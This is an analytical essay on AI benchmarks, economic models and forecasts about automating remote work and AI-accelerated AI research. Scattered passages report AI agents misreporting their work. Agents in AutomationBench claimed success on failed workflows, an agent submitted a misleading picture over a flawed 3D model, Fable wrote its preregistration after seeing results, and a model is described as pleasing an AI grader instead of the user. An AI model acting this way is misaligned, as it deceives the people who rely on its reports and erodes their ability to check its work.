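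A flawed draft can still save time, though perhaps not much. Suppose an employee needs ten hours to write a report, or three hours to check an AI's draft because nobody knows in advance which parts are wrong. If the unmet 35% of the criteria represent 35% of the work, fixing the draft takes another 3.5 hours and the employer saves 3.5 hours. If they are the hardest part and take six hours to fix, the employer saves only one hour.

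Hong and colleagues suspect that the models meet the easier criteria first. In research design, for example, models could suggest promising directions but struggled to turn them into workable experiments. Astra ran a pilot experiment on other AI models with a token budget so low that 22% of the runs couldn't return an answer, then presented these failures as an important finding about the models' abilities.

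#### The task Epoch handed over

Fable 5.1 did well enough on one task, making basic charts, that Epoch removed the task from the test and now partly automates that step in its daily work. The model could usually produce an acceptable chart in one try.

This is task automation in practice, and it affects how to interpret the scores. If Epoch removes tasks once a model can do them, the remaining tasks are always ones that models fail. A model could therefore take over a growing share of Epoch's work while its test score barely changed.

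The same caution applies to the November follow-up. Epoch tested six models, including Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra, which by then led its overall index of AI capabilities. Hong (2026) reported in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* that none of the six met the standard Epoch expects of employees. This is good evidence that neither Fable 5.2 nor GPT-6.2 Astra could replace an Epoch researcher who does all these tasks, but it doesn't show that the models had stopped improving.

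### Work with the context supplied, and without it

Models look much more capable on GDPval, OpenAI's test of economically valuable tasks. Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues built it with professionals from 44 occupations who averaged 14 years' experience. The tasks include legal briefs, sales forecasts and slide decks. Other experts compare the AI's work with a professional's without knowing which is which.

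Transformer's *AI models are getting really good at things you do at work* reported that Claude Opus 4.1 nearly matched the professionals when OpenAI released the test in autumn 2025, and that OpenAI's own models had gone from winning roughly 10% of comparisons to 35% in a year. AI lost mainly because of poor formatting or failure to follow instructions exactly, rather than factual errors, according to One Useful Thing's *Real AI Agents and Real Work*.

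Differences between the tests may explain why this result seems inconsistent with the 2.5% on the *Remote Labor Index* in the same season. GDPval's tasks take an expert four to seven hours, compared with an average of 29 for the Index's freelance projects, and involve far less video and 3D modelling. They also come with nearly everything the model needs. Transformer found that models did less well in occupations that depend on relationships built over time or on working out what a client really wants. The two tests also count success differently. An AI whose work is better than the expert's half the time and unusable the other half would tie on average on GDPval, but few employers would keep using it.

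A test called AA-Briefcase makes the context harder to find. Its projects would take weeks, and the relevant facts are scattered among thousands of emails, chat messages, meeting transcripts and data files. Claude Fable 5 did best, but met every criterion on only 3% of the tasks, according to The Decoder's *New benchmark exposes how badly AI struggles with real knowledge work*. On 31 of the 91 tasks, no model met even half the criteria. Fable 5 cost just over $31 per task, far less than several weeks of salary, so the obstacle to automating work like this is the quality of the output rather than the cost of running the model.

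OpenAI has since built a successor to GDPval with longer projects in consulting, finance and design. GPT-6.2 Astra, released in November 2026, scored 6.2 percentage points higher on it than GPT-6 Astra while producing 22% fewer tokens. IBTimes UK's *OpenAI Launches GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol in ChatGPT Work* (2026) also gives results for Agents' Last Exam, a set of 122 multi-step professional assignments. GPT-6.2 Astra scored 5.2 points higher on this test than GPT-6 Astra at less than a third of the cost, and 5.5 points higher than Fable 5.2 at about a twentieth of the cost.

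These gaps show that AI's professional work is getting better and much cheaper, but they don't show how often a client would accept it. The Agents' Last Exam figures also include partial credit, so they have the same weakness as Epoch's 65%.

#### Mollick's trials

Ethan Mollick, a professor of entrepreneurship, gave Claude Fable 5.2 several open-ended assignments before its release in November 2026 and described them in the newsletter One Useful Thing. Mollick defined AGI as an AI that matches most human experts at most intellectual tasks on a computer, and concluded that Fable was "almost" there. That definition is about performance, and Mollick noted that it leaves out most jobs, which also involve other people and the physical world.

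The most impressive result for this question came when Mollick asked Fable to turn a tiny USB keyboard with a few light-up keys into a games console. There were apparently no public instructions, so Fable read the code of the two programs that control the keyboard, worked out how to set the lights and read the knob and joystick, and wrote six games that worked on the first attempt.

Fable also wrote a research paper on what happens when governments change company registration fees. The paper found that registrations rose by about 17% when Colorado cut its fee from $50 to $1, without a comparable rise in later business activity. Mollick spent less than an hour on the paper and thought it was better than he would expect from second-year doctoral students. But it was 182 pages long, because Fable had answered every criticism with a new analysis and never cut anything. The assignment required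 Fable to preregister the study, which means committing publicly to a method before seeing the results. Fable instead kept its plans inside the project, and wrote some of them after earlier results had come in.

In another trial, Fable rebuilt a notoriously demanding literature course that W. H. Auden taught in 1941. The first version was accurate but dull, and the next turned poetry into a children's game about ringing bells. Fable fixed each fault within minutes once Mollick pointed it out, but it didn't find any of them itself.

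Mollick's trials cover more kinds of work than most tests, but the judgements come from one enthusiastic user. In the most ambitious trial, Fable designed a business that would tell equipment sellers about park and water projects before cities invited bids, and read the public agendas of 201 local governments to produce the first issues. It estimated that the business had a 20% to 40% chance of success. Mollick stopped the trial early because he worried that customers would pay for something poor, so the trial did not show whether Fable could run the business.

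### Missing skills and poor learning

One way to sort these failures is by what would fix them. If more training before release would fix a failure for every client, the model lacks a skill. If the agent had the information it needed, or could easily have got it, but didn't use it, the agent learned poorly. Many cases involve both.

| Failure | Likely cause |
|---|---|
| Corrupted or unusable files | Missing skill with software |
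| Flawed 3D model behind a good picture | Missing skill, then a misleading submission |
| House that changes between views | Missing skill at making and judging images |
| Cluttered chart despite examples of house style | Poor learning, perhaps also poor visual judgement |
| Details missed among thousands of files | Mostly poor learning |
| Low token budget mistaken for a finding | Failure to notice an error |
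| Paper of 182 pages | Unclear |

Developers can train models to operate software, since the skill is the same for every employer, and models are already improving at it quickly. OpenAI reports that GPT-6 Astra scored 72.6% on OSWorld 2.0, a test of computer use, in about 40 minutes per task, while GPT-5.6 Sol had scored 65.7% in about 75 minutes. If this continues, many of the failures from the first round of the *Remote Labor Index* should disappear even if models don't learn more efficiently.

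**Judging images** is probably also, at least partly, a missing skill. Mazeika and colleagues attributed many failures, especially in architecture, games and web design, to agents' inability to check and correct their own work. That sounds like poor self-monitoring, which is part of learning, but an agent that can't see that a wall is in the wrong place will miss the mistake however carefully it checks. Better vision would help it with every building.

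**Picking up a house style** is harder to classify. Epoch gave Fable 5.1 many examples of its graphics, but the model still produced a chart crammed with too much information, while a human designer made a simple one. Fable may have failed to learn the style, or it may have learned the style but been unable to tell that its own chart broke the rules. Epoch could test which by showing the model new pairs of charts and asking which chart in each pair fits Epoch's style. If Fable chose correctly, it had learned something from the examples that it couldn't yet put into practice.

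**Gathering context** is more clearly a matter of learning. In AA-Briefcase, a model has to work out from scattered messages what the project requires, much as a new employee does. The Decoder reported that weaker models missed relevant files or produced unusable work, while stronger ones met the obvious requirements but missed details that could be found only by combining several sources. Developers can train the general skill of searching thoroughly, but they can't teach a model in advance which of a particular client's emails contradicts the contract.

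**Noticing one's own error** may be the most important of these for unsupervised work. In AutomationBench, a test of office workflows that span several applications, models reported success in most of the cases where they had failed. Zapier's *AutomationBench AI benchmark leaderboard* gives the share of failures reported as successes in one analysis as 72% for Claude Opus, 84% for GPT-5.4 and 91% for Gemini. Those were older models, and Zapier sells workflow automation. Hindustan Times' *Anthropic's new Claude Fable and Mythos models deliver momentum ahead of IPO* reported that, by November 2026, Gemini 4 Carbon completed 53.9% of the workflows correctly and Fable 5.2 completed 51.4%. Even if newer models admit failure more often, an employer who can't tell which workflows were completed correctly has to check all of them.

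An agent can detect its mistake and still report success. GPT-5.5 may have produced the attractive picture because it couldn't repair the 3D model, which would mean that it detected the problem but responded badly. The blogger thezvi, in *Astra 6.2's Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb*, described GPT-6.2 Astra as good at producing what an AI grader would rate highly, but bad at working out what the user wanted. More efficient learning wouldn't necessarily fix that, since an efficient learner can also quickly learn to please a bad grader.

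#### Which cause matters more

When the first *Remote Labor Index* results came out, Dan Hendrycks, one of the researchers behind it, pointed out that agents lacked long-term memory and couldn't learn continually from experience (Futurism, *A New Paper Tested AI's Ability to Do Actually Online Freelance Work*).

That is true of the models, but it explains few of the index's results. Each project is separate and comes with its own files, so the agent doesn't have to remember a previous client. Long-term memory wouldn't have fixed a video that ran for eight seconds instead of eight minutes. Experience might have helped indirectly, since human designers get good at Blender by using it for years, but developers can supply that kind of experience in training. Most of the 2025 failures therefore seem to come from missing skills.

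The mix of failures seems to be changing. The failures Epoch found in October 2026 involved unstated standards and unnoticed mistakes more than broken files, and AA-Briefcase shows the same difference between stronger and weaker models. We should expect this if developers train models in the skills that many employers need and leave local knowledge until last. But the tests contain different work, so they can't show how much of the change comes from the models.

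### What a fresh start can measure

In all these tests, the model starts each task without experience of the earlier ones. The tests mainly measure what it can already do, plus whatever it can learn from the materials during the task, so they are good tests of whether it could do a particular piece of work now but weak tests of whether it has human-level learning ability.

A low score can't show that a model lacks human-level learning ability, because its work is compared with that of people with long experience. Epoch's test is a fairer test of a newcomer because it supplies the context a new employee would have. But a new employee can also ask questions and revise a rejected draft, and nobody expects their first chart to be as good as an experienced designer's.

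A high score wouldn't prove human-level learning either, because the developer may have trained the system in the skills the test requires. Epoch AI argues that because the tasks in such tests are well defined and largely self-contained, even very high scores would suggest that workers could delegate more, not that a machine could do the whole job. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam makes the same complaint about AI testing generally, which favours tasks with clear right answers because they are easier to grade.

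Some results are evidence about learning within a task. Fable had to discover how the USB keyboard worked to make games for it, and its success suggests that the ability to explore unfamiliar systems in ARC-AGI-3 extends to at least some practical work. The cluttered chart is evidence on the other side. But one success and one failure can't establish a success rate, and neither result shows how much experience a person would need.

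Researchers could learn more from the same tasks by varying how many examples the agent gets. Epoch could give one copy of a model no examples of its house style, another five and a third fifty, and do the same with designers new to the organisation. The improvement from each extra example would measure in-context learning, regardless of starting skill.

Repeating tasks would test whether the learning lasts. Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (July 2026) reported little sign that models improved when they played the board game *Earthborne Rangers* repeatedly, although newer agents have improved over repeated attempts at text games. A version for office work could give an agent a second project from a client who had corrected its first. Mollick's corrections fixed the Auden course website within minutes. If Fable then built a course on another poet and again began with dull pages and tests, it would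 have learned nothing from those corrections about what Mollick wanted.

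## Why an automatable job may still be done by a person

Even if a machine could do a claims handler's whole job for less than the wage, the insurer might still employ the handler for years, because nobody has reorganised the department or because the regulator wants a person to sign every refusal. Such obstacles delay automation without changing what the machine can do, so employment figures are a poor guide to capability.

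### Adoption at the speed of institutions

In *AI as Normal Technology*, the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argue that how quickly AI changes the economy depends on institutions, and they expect its transformative effects to unfold "over decades". A model has little economic effect until somebody builds a useful product around it, employers reorganise their work, staff learn to use it, and laws and professional norms allow it. Better models don't make these steps much faster. American factories took decades to benefit fully from electricity for similar reasons.

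Narayanan and Kapoor conclude that no capability threshold would have immediate effects, however AGI is defined. They also expect people to move to tasks that machines don't yet do, but this is doubtful for remote work, because an AI with human-level learning ability could learn the new remote jobs too.

Radiology is a common example. Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of neural networks, said in 2016 that people should stop training radiologists. According to the magazine Prospect, the Mayo Clinic now uses more than 250 AI models, mostly in radiology, and has 55% more radiologists than in 2016. Hinton has since withdrawn the prediction.

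This example is a good reason not to predict the end of an occupation from a machine's skill at one of its tasks, but it is weak evidence for slow adoption. The clinic adopted AI enthusiastically. It kept hiring radiologists at least partly because they also do things its models can't, such as guiding a needle for a biopsy, so the whole job was never automatable.

### The skilled immigrant

Steven Byrnes, an AI safety researcher, thinks electricity is the wrong comparison. In a passage Patel quoted in December 2025, Byrnes asked how highly skilled, experienced and entrepreneurial immigrants join an economy immediately, and added that "AGI will be able to do those things too".

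The argument depends on the difference between a tool and a replacement. An illustrator may need years to get the most out of new drawing software, but a client who finds that a machine draws well enough can stop commissioning illustrators immediately.

Patel thinks AGI would be easier to hire than a person. It could read a firm's messages and files in minutes and start with what the firm's other copies had learned. Employers struggle to tell good applicants from bad ones, but once they have tested one copy of a model, they know what other copies will be like. Patel therefore dismissed slow diffusion as "cope" when people used it to explain why AI was not yet very valuable outside programming. He argued that if the models really were like human workers, firms would be willing to spend trillions of dollars a year on them.

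In *four ways econ makes people dumber re future ai* (2025), Byrnes uses "AGI" in a demanding sense, to mean a system that can autonomously do what ambitious adults do, including founding companies and learning new skills. A human-level learner might start without a profession, more like a bright school-leaver than an experienced immigrant. It would need training before it could do a job, but only once for each occupation, because employers could copy the trained system.

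With that adjustment, the reply implies that most of the delay from training and integration would disappear. Staff wouldn't have to learn a new tool, because the machine would learn the job. The firm wouldn't have to redesign its work first, because the machine could use the same software as the person it replaced, report to the same manager and ask the same colleagues for help. If established firms still refused to use such machines, new firms could use them and charge less.

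The reply doesn't apply to delays caused by law, which immigrants face too. A surgeon or lawyer who moves abroad often can't practise until a licensing body approves them, however skilled they are. A machine may need the same approval but not be allowed to take the exam.

Liability could also keep a person in the job. Insurers may not cover a machine's advice until courts have decided who pays for its mistakes, which can take years.

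**Access to data** could delay automation even in jobs that don't require a licence. A new employee can see client files under an employment contract, but sending the same files to an outside AI company might breach confidentiality. Without those files, a human-level learner would have little information about the particular workplace to learn from. The employer could solve this by running the model on its own computers, if the developer allowed it.

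Immigrants who go straight into important jobs are exceptional, and many others start well below the level of their qualifications because employers don't yet trust them. Immigrants also arrive gradually. An economy that easily absorbs a thousand foreign accountants might have more trouble with a million copies of an AI accountant, if only because someone has to decide what each copy may sign, spend and access.

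Byrnes is probably right about a firm's own market research or internal software, where the firm owns the data and nobody needs a licence. For a tax opinion or a medical report, Narayanan and Kapoor could be right even after machines can do the work perfectly, because legislators can keep a licensing rule for as long as they want.

### Scarce computing power

People might also keep working because there isn't enough computing power for machines to do all the work they are capable of. In *We Won't Be Missed*, a chapter for a National Bureau of Economic Research conference volume, Restrepo (2025) works out what would happen to wages and growth in that case. Restrepo is an economist at Yale and sits on Anthropic's Economic Advisory Council.

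Restrepo's AGI can do all human work, including physical work through machines. Each kind of work takes a certain amount of computing to replicate, and the total supply of computing is limited at any moment but keeps growing. The result depends on a distinction between two kinds of work:

- *Bottleneck work* is work that a growing economy needs more and more of. If its quantity stays fixed, either growth stops or its price rises without limit. Restrepo's likely examples include producing energy, logistics and science.
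- *Accessory work* can stay fixed, at a limited price, while the rest of the economy grows. Restrepo suggests crafts, live performance and hospitality, and perhaps design and customer support, which people can often do remotely.

Restrepo shows why comparative advantage fails to protect people in bottleneck work, even though they can specialise in the work where machines' lead is smallest.

In a hypothetical industry that builds power stations, each project needs one design and one round of purchasing. A machine uses one unit of computing for a design and four for the purchasing, so people specialise in purchasing, and they can handle 1,000 projects a year. With 1,000 units of computing, machines produce 1,000 designs, which matches the number of projects people can handle.

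If computing grows to 10,000 units and machines do only design, they produce 10,000 designs, but people can still do the purchasing for only 1,000 of them. The industry can instead complete 2,800 projects by moving 7,200 units into purchasing and leaving 2,800 for design. Machines then do the purchasing for 1,800 projects, and people do it for the other 1,000. At 100,000 units, the industry completes 20,800 projects, and people do less than 5% of the purchasing.

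The purchasers still have jobs, but each round of purchasing now saves four units of computing, so nobody will pay them more for it than those four units cost. In Restrepo's model, this limit eventually applies to everyone's wages. The economy keeps growing with the supply of computing, but wages stop growing and labour's share of national income falls towards zero.

People can keep the whole job when the work is accessory. Customer support, for example, could stay with people while computing time is worth more in chip design. They keep the job because so many people want it that they will do it for less than the computing would cost. Strictly speaking, the job isn't automatable while this lasts, though a machine could do the work if computing cost less.

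#### How scarce computing might be

Restrepo cites estimates that a human brain performs 10¹⁶ to 10¹⁸ operations a second and that all the world's computers together perform about 10²¹. On those figures, the computers would match only 1,000 to 100,000 brains, while the United States alone has more than 15 million remote jobs. Computing power would then be scarce for years after a machine reached human-level learning ability.

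But the 2023 estimate for the world's computers is now too low, and a machine may need less computing than a brain to do the same job. Claude Fable 5's attempts at weeks-long office projects cost only about $31 each, although nearly all fell short.

A sudden rise in demand could make computing more expensive. Restrepo compares a transition limited by computing with one limited by technology. In the first, firms automate a worker's tasks starting with those that need the least computing, and total wages never fall during the transition. In the second, firms automate each kind of work as soon as machines can do it, and wages for that work may drop abruptly.

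If AI reached human-level learning ability, many remote jobs might become technically possible to automate within a short time. Firms would then compete for the computing to do it, and they would first automate the jobs that paid the most per unit of computing required.

### Customers who want a person

Some customers may prefer a person even when a machine's work is just as good. Chess programs have been stronger than any human for decades, yet people still watch human champions because they enjoy seeing what a person can achieve. Some people pay extra for a handmade suit. A bereaved client may want a counsellor who feels something, rather than a machine that only recognises grief.

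Among remote jobs, this argument is strongest for therapy, tutoring and pastoral work. It hardly applies to payroll, claims processing or back-end programming, where the customer never meets the worker and often doesn't know that one exists.

People can also mistake the usual way of getting something for the thing they want. Many taxpayers who liked their accountant switched to tax software because they mainly wanted a correct return. People will also give up most preferences for a large enough benefit. Restrepo asks whether parents would keep a sick child from a far better machine doctor because it lacked the human touch. Almost none would, so people probably prefer human doctors only as long as machines aren't much better.

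Whether clients' preference for a human worker prevents a job from being automatable depends on how strong the preference is. If clients reject any work done by a machine, the job isn't automatable, because a machine can't do it acceptably. If they would accept the machine's work but some will pay more for a person, the job is automatable, and a few people can still make a living from it.

Many people also think a person ought to make certain decisions, such as how long to send someone to prison. Some think this because they expect human judges to decide better, and they would have to reconsider if machines became fairer and more accurate. Others think that only a person can take moral responsibility for punishing another person, so they would still object however much the machine improved.

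The second view could keep some work with people indefinitely, but it applies to few remote jobs, and often to only part of each. For example, a court could reserve sentencing for judges and still let machines do the legal research and prepare the files.

### The gains from automating remote work

Obstacles that cost a lot are harder to maintain, and Barnett's analysis for Epoch AI gives a rough idea of the cost. It treats national output, Y, as the product of remote work, R, and all other work, N:

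Y = A[αR^ρ + (1 − α)N^ρ]^(1/ρ)

A stands for technology, α is the weight given to remote work, and ρ reflects how easily one kind of work can replace the other. Economists usually express ρ as the elasticity of substitution, 1 ÷ (1 − ρ). Barnett tried a pessimistic elasticity of 0.5, borrowed from estimates for food and other goods, and an optimistic one of 10, based loosely on how well the economy coped when people began working from home in 2020. He set the remote share of work at 34%, from his count of tasks. He also assumed that AI would multiply the number of remote workers by 100 to 1,000 and that half the displaced people would move to other work. With an elasticity of 0.5, output doubles before in-person work limits further growth. With an elasticity of 10, which Barnett considers more realistic, output grows more than tenfold.

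The model assumes tens of billions of digital workers, so it describes a time when computing is no longer scarce. It also concerns national output, whereas a partner in an accountancy firm deciding whether to replace staff will consider the firm's wage bill and the risk of being sued.

Even on the pessimistic assumptions, a government that reserved all remote work for people would give up about half of what its country could produce, and would find the rule hard to keep if other countries didn't adopt it. Reserving a few jobs, such as judge, would reduce output very little. Narrow restrictions are therefore likely to last longer than broad ones.

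### Employment in late 2026

By late 2026 the clearest sign of AI in employment statistics was that firms were hiring fewer young people in some occupations. Most studies compare occupations by their *exposure* to AI, meaning how many of their tasks AI could do or help with. Many exposed jobs are remote, but the two categories aren't the same.

*Canaries in the Coal Mine?* (Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen, 2025) used records from ADP, the largest payroll software provider in the United States. According to Warszawa w Pigułce's *Sztuczna inteligencja nie musi powodować zwolnień*, the August 2026 revision found that employment of people aged 22 to 25 fell by about 11% in the occupations more exposed to AI between November 2022 and June 2026, while it rose by about 10% in less exposed occupations. Young people's employment in the more exposed occupations was therefore about 19% lower than if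 it had kept pace with the less exposed ones. The main cause was reduced hiring rather than layoffs.

The 2025 version found that employment of experienced workers in exposed occupations was stable. The result held when the researchers left out occupations that people can do remotely, so the decline is unlikely to be just a side effect of remote work, such as the difficulty of training juniors over video. But it also means the finding isn't specifically about remote jobs.

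*Generative AI* (Bergeaud, Bertheau and colleagues) describes a similar pattern in France. *Après ChatGPT, moins d’embauches pour les juniors, quels risques pour l’avenir ?* (Bertheau, 2026) reports that permanent hires of people aged 21 to 29 have fallen since late 2022 by 28.3% in the most exposed occupations and by 7.5% in the least exposed. The number of contracts ending has also fallen. Total employment at firms that report using AI intensively doesn't differ significantly from that at other firms.

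The results for the rest of Europe conflict. Infobae's *Cómo puede afectar la inteligencia artificial a los empleos de entrada* (2026) reported that full-time employment of Germans aged 20 to 24 in highly exposed occupations has fallen by 14% since 2022, from about 279,000 to 239,000, although total employment in those occupations grew by 1.8%. But Eurofound, which studied all 27 EU countries and classified occupations by how much their workers actually use AI, found no disproportionate effect on young people. The share of newly hired young people entering high-use occupations rose from 27.7% in 2019 to 30.3% in 2025. Hiring also slowed for workers aged 30 to 49.

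The most direct evidence on remote-capable occupations comes from Fairlie and Wu (2026), in *The Early Impacts of AI on Employment among Recent College Graduates*. They used the US government's monthly household survey and found no unusual rise in unemployment among recent graduates in the summer of 2026, even after counting those who wanted a job but weren't looking for one. They found some evidence that unemployment was higher in occupations where remote work is more available. AI might be the cause, but employers could also be moving remote jobs abroad or finding it hard to settle new graduates into them.

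In a YouGov survey of 1,250 American workers in July and August 2026, about 3% said they had lost a job to AI since 2023, while about 9% said AI had helped them get a promotion or other advancement, according to SmarterArticles' *AI and the Jobs Never Posted* (2026). A survey of workers can't count the jobs that firms decided not to advertise, and people don't always know why they lost a job.

#### What employment can reveal about capability

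We should expect falling recruitment with few layoffs if AI does some of the tasks in a job. When three people can do the work of four, a firm can avoid a layoff by not replacing the next person who leaves. It also makes sense that young workers would be affected first, because a new graduate offers mostly general knowledge, which developers can train into a model, while an experienced colleague also knows the clients. But hiring also slowed generally after the post-pandemic boom, and none of these studies can establish exactly how much of the decline AI caused.

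Total employment may be stable only because law, liability and habit are delaying the adoption of machines that could do the jobs. The French comparison is more informative, because firms that use AI intensively have already overcome some of these obstacles. If their AI could do whole jobs cheaply, we would expect them to need noticeably fewer staff, unless lower costs brought in enough new business to keep everyone busy. Their similar staffing suggests that their AI was mostly doing tasks within jobs.

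A large fall in employment would also be ambiguous evidence of what AI can do. Fairlie and Wu quote the investor Marc Andreessen, who called AI an excuse for cuts that firms wanted to make anyway and said that until December 2025 it wasn't good enough to do the jobs they were cutting. Firms could also dismiss people because they expect AI to improve, and rehire them if it doesn't.

The American figures also end in August 2026 or earlier, before OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra on 3 September, so they can't show what the newest models can do. Even the graduates who started looking for work that summer were mostly competing with older models.

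## Forecasts of human-level learning and of full remote automation

Forecasters of AGI and remote work may be predicting when AI will match humans' ability to learn, when it will be able to do every remote job, or when it will actually do them all. These events could be years apart, because an AI that learns as well as a human would still have to learn each job, and employers would have to choose to use it. Some forecasters who seem to disagree by decades are therefore predicting different events. But they also disagree about whether AI could take over AI research and discover a better way to learn.

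### What the forecasters are forecasting

In June 2025 Dwarkesh Patel gave a 50% chance that AI would learn on the job as a person does by 2032. This is close to a forecast of human-level learning, though it covers jobs rather than every human skill. In November 2026 he expected superintelligence by 2030, and possibly as early as 2027. He defined superintelligence as AIs at least as good as the best human experts in every field, which is a much harder target than human-level learning. Earlier in 2026 he would have said superintelligence was most of a decade away.

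Patel still doesn't think current models can learn jobs. When a reader objected that AI was nowhere near this good in an ordinary job, Patel replied that GPT-6 could solve a Millennium Prize problem, one of the most famous in mathematics, but couldn't be his video editor. His forecast changed because he came to believe AI would soon be very good at AI research.

In *The case for multi-decade AI timelines*, Ege Erdil (2025) gave a median forecast of about 20 years, or roughly 2045, for the full automation of remote work, and a 30% chance that it would happen within ten years. No benchmark tracks how much remote work AI can do, so Erdil extrapolated Nvidia's revenue. He estimated that remote jobs worldwide pay about $20 trillion a year. If Nvidia's revenue kept growing at its recent percentage rate, it would reach that figure in seven or eight years, but he expected growth to slow, as it did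 for internet companies after 2000.

This forecast relies on revenue, so it is closer to a forecast of when machines will do the work than of when they could. The $20 trillion figure may also be too high. If machines did the same work for a tenth of the wages, revenue would have to reach only $2 trillion, and if it doubled every year, it would get there more than three years sooner. Erdil doubted that machines would be so cheap at first, because he expected them to need at least as much computing as the brains of the people they replaced.

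In *AI researchers debate what we should do next*, Patel (2026) gives 2040 as Erdil's latest median for "full automation" and does not mention remote work. His median for remote work is therefore 2040, or possibly earlier if the phrase also covers physical work. That is at least five years earlier than it was in April 2025.

Daniel Kokotajlo expects all this much sooner. He runs the AI Futures Project, which published *AI 2027*, a scenario in which AI takes over AI research and soon surpasses people at nearly everything. *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026), which Kokotajlo co-wrote, gave a 35% to 65% chance, depending on the forecaster, that AI able to automate all white-collar work will exist before 2028. The forecasters were estimating what AI could do, not what employers would use it for, and they assumed that nobody deliberately slows development.

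AI researchers give much later dates in surveys. Sarma and colleagues cite a 2023 survey by Grace and colleagues, the newest large one as of early 2026. The median forecast was 2047 for machines that outperform people at every task and 2116 for the full automation of labour.

The 69-year gap is strange, because an occupation consists of tasks, and a machine that beat people at every task could do every occupation. Sarma and colleagues explain that full automation also requires economic deployment, but the survey asked when every occupation would become automatable and told respondents to consider feasibility rather than adoption. People may be more cautious when they imagine particular jobs than when they think about tasks in general. Sarma and colleagues note that rewording the same question can move the answers by ten to fifteen years.

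The survey is also old for a field in which forecasts change quickly. Between 2022 and 2023, its median forecast for when AI could do all tasks moved 13 years earlier, and its median for all occupations moved 48 years earlier. By early 2026, prediction markets and models based on computing trends put AGI in the 2030s.

| Forecaster | Made in | Target | Forecast |
|---|---|---|---|
| Patel | June 2025 | AI that learns on the job like a person | Even odds by 2032 |
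| Patel | November 2026 | AI as good as the best experts in every field | By 2030 |
| Erdil | April 2025 | Full automation of remote work | Median about 2045 |
| Erdil, quoted by Patel | November 2026 | "Full automation" | Median 2040 |
| Lifland and colleagues | November 2026 | AI able to automate all white-collar work | 35–65% before 2028 |
| AI researchers | 2023 | Machines better than people at every task | Median 2047 |
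| AI researchers | 2023 | Every occupation automatable | Median 2116 |

Individual forecasts can also change quickly. In December 2025, AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (2025) put the full automation of coding three to five years later than the team's earlier model had. Four months later, the group's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) moved Kokotajlo's median for full coding automation from late 2029 to mid-2028. According to thezvi's *Quickly, There's No Time*, Eli Lifland's median for a superhuman AI researcher, a system that a company would dismiss all its human researchers to keep, then moved from about 2030 to 2027 in November. That change was mostly a response to a single report on how fast Anthropic is improving its models.

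### How a poor learner might discover a better way to learn

Patel's doubts in 2025 were about models that don't get better at a job by doing it, and about developers who have to pay for each new skill. If developers had to build every skill this way, automating all remote work would take a long time. Automated AI research could avoid the problem:

1. AI becomes as good as the best people at AI research, although it still needs far more practice than they do to learn anything new.
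2. Many copies of it work on AI research, which speeds up a lot.
3. They discover a learning method as sample-efficient as a person's.
4. The method also works on ordinary jobs.
5. Employers supply the experience that a system using it needs to learn each job.

#### Why AI research might be easier to automate than other jobs

Patel's main evidence comes from mathematics. In 2023 models couldn't reliably add four-digit numbers. In 2025 they won a gold medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad, and in 2026 one solved a Millennium Prize problem in 88 hours. A mathematician can check a proof even if its author understands nothing else, so models could practise on a huge number of problems.

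The philosopher Toby Ord objected that there is very little evidence that AI can ask powerful questions or open up new fields. Patel replied that this matters less in AI research than in mathematics, because mathematicians want to understand concepts, while AI companies mainly want to know whether a change makes training cheaper or a model better, which they can find out by trying it. He also thinks many advances in AI come from combining known ideas. For example, researchers had already identified the main mechanism of the transformer, the design behind today's language models, before the transformer was published in 2017. Patel's friend Sholto Douglas believes somebody could have invented the transformer two years earlier.

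Building a system that learns as well as a person requires deciding how to measure that ability. Cindy Wu, responding to Patel on X, argued that most of the work of building AGI is turning vague goals into measures that a model can't cheat. Patel suggested several measures, such as how quickly a system masters a video game it has never seen, or whether one trained only on texts from before 1700 could work out general relativity.

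These would be good measures of learning, but a system could do well on one and still be unable to learn a job. GPT-6 Astra already learns ARC Prize's unfamiliar puzzle games in fewer moves than people do, yet Patel says GPT-6 can't automate white-collar work. Patel would answer that real improvements in learning show up on many measures at once, so researchers wouldn't have to rely on one.

Wu also thought that Patel underestimated the work of producing data. Patel and Jerry Han, a student at Princeton, had compared public training datasets and model designs from 2019 to 2026. They found that better data explained more of the progress in pretraining than better designs did. Most of the improvement in data came from filtering it and generating it artificially, which AI researchers can do without expertise in other fields. This is a good reply to Wu for pretraining, but a less convincing one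 for reinforcement learning, where developers still pay lawyers and bankers to show models how to do their work.

Erdil's first objection was that a researcher's job is much messier than writing code and interpreting results, so automating it shouldn't be much easier than automating remote work in general. He gets some support from Epoch AI's October test, in which models struggled to design workable experiments. Forethought's *Data bottlenecks won’t prevent an intelligence explosion* (2026) concedes that a lack of data might significantly delay the automation of research, though it is optimistic about the later steps. Developers have plenty of examples of code but few of good judgement about which experiments to run.

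#### Whether research is already speeding up

METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models, spent 11 weeks at Anthropic between August and October 2026. Its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) concluded that the company was improving its models about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025. METR wouldn't be surprised if the true figure were 1.3 or 3 times. Its best guess was that AI accounted for about 80% of the speed-up. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* reported that METR ruled out faster growth in training compute as the cause.

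This was much faster than many forecasters expected. According to thezvi's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, Ryan Greenblatt had predicted a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 times for 2026. Kokotajlo's model had given less than a 4% chance to the speed-up his team inferred from METR's findings.

Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, so outsiders can't check it. The estimate also depends on which models METR counts, and falls to 1.4 times when it includes models from all developers, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR but not on this assessment, wrote in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (2026) that a naive extrapolation would give superintelligence within a year. But Cotra also thought the debate urgently needed much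 more and better evidence, according to Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026).

Google DeepMind had reached a different conclusion a month earlier, reporting no significant speed-up in its own work, according to Decrypt's *Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet* (2026). AI wrote most of the company's production code, but about 88% of code changes still needed a person to steer or contribute. Its internal index of capabilities had risen at a steady rate, and the company attributed Gemini 4 Argon's unusually high score to more computing and organisational investment.

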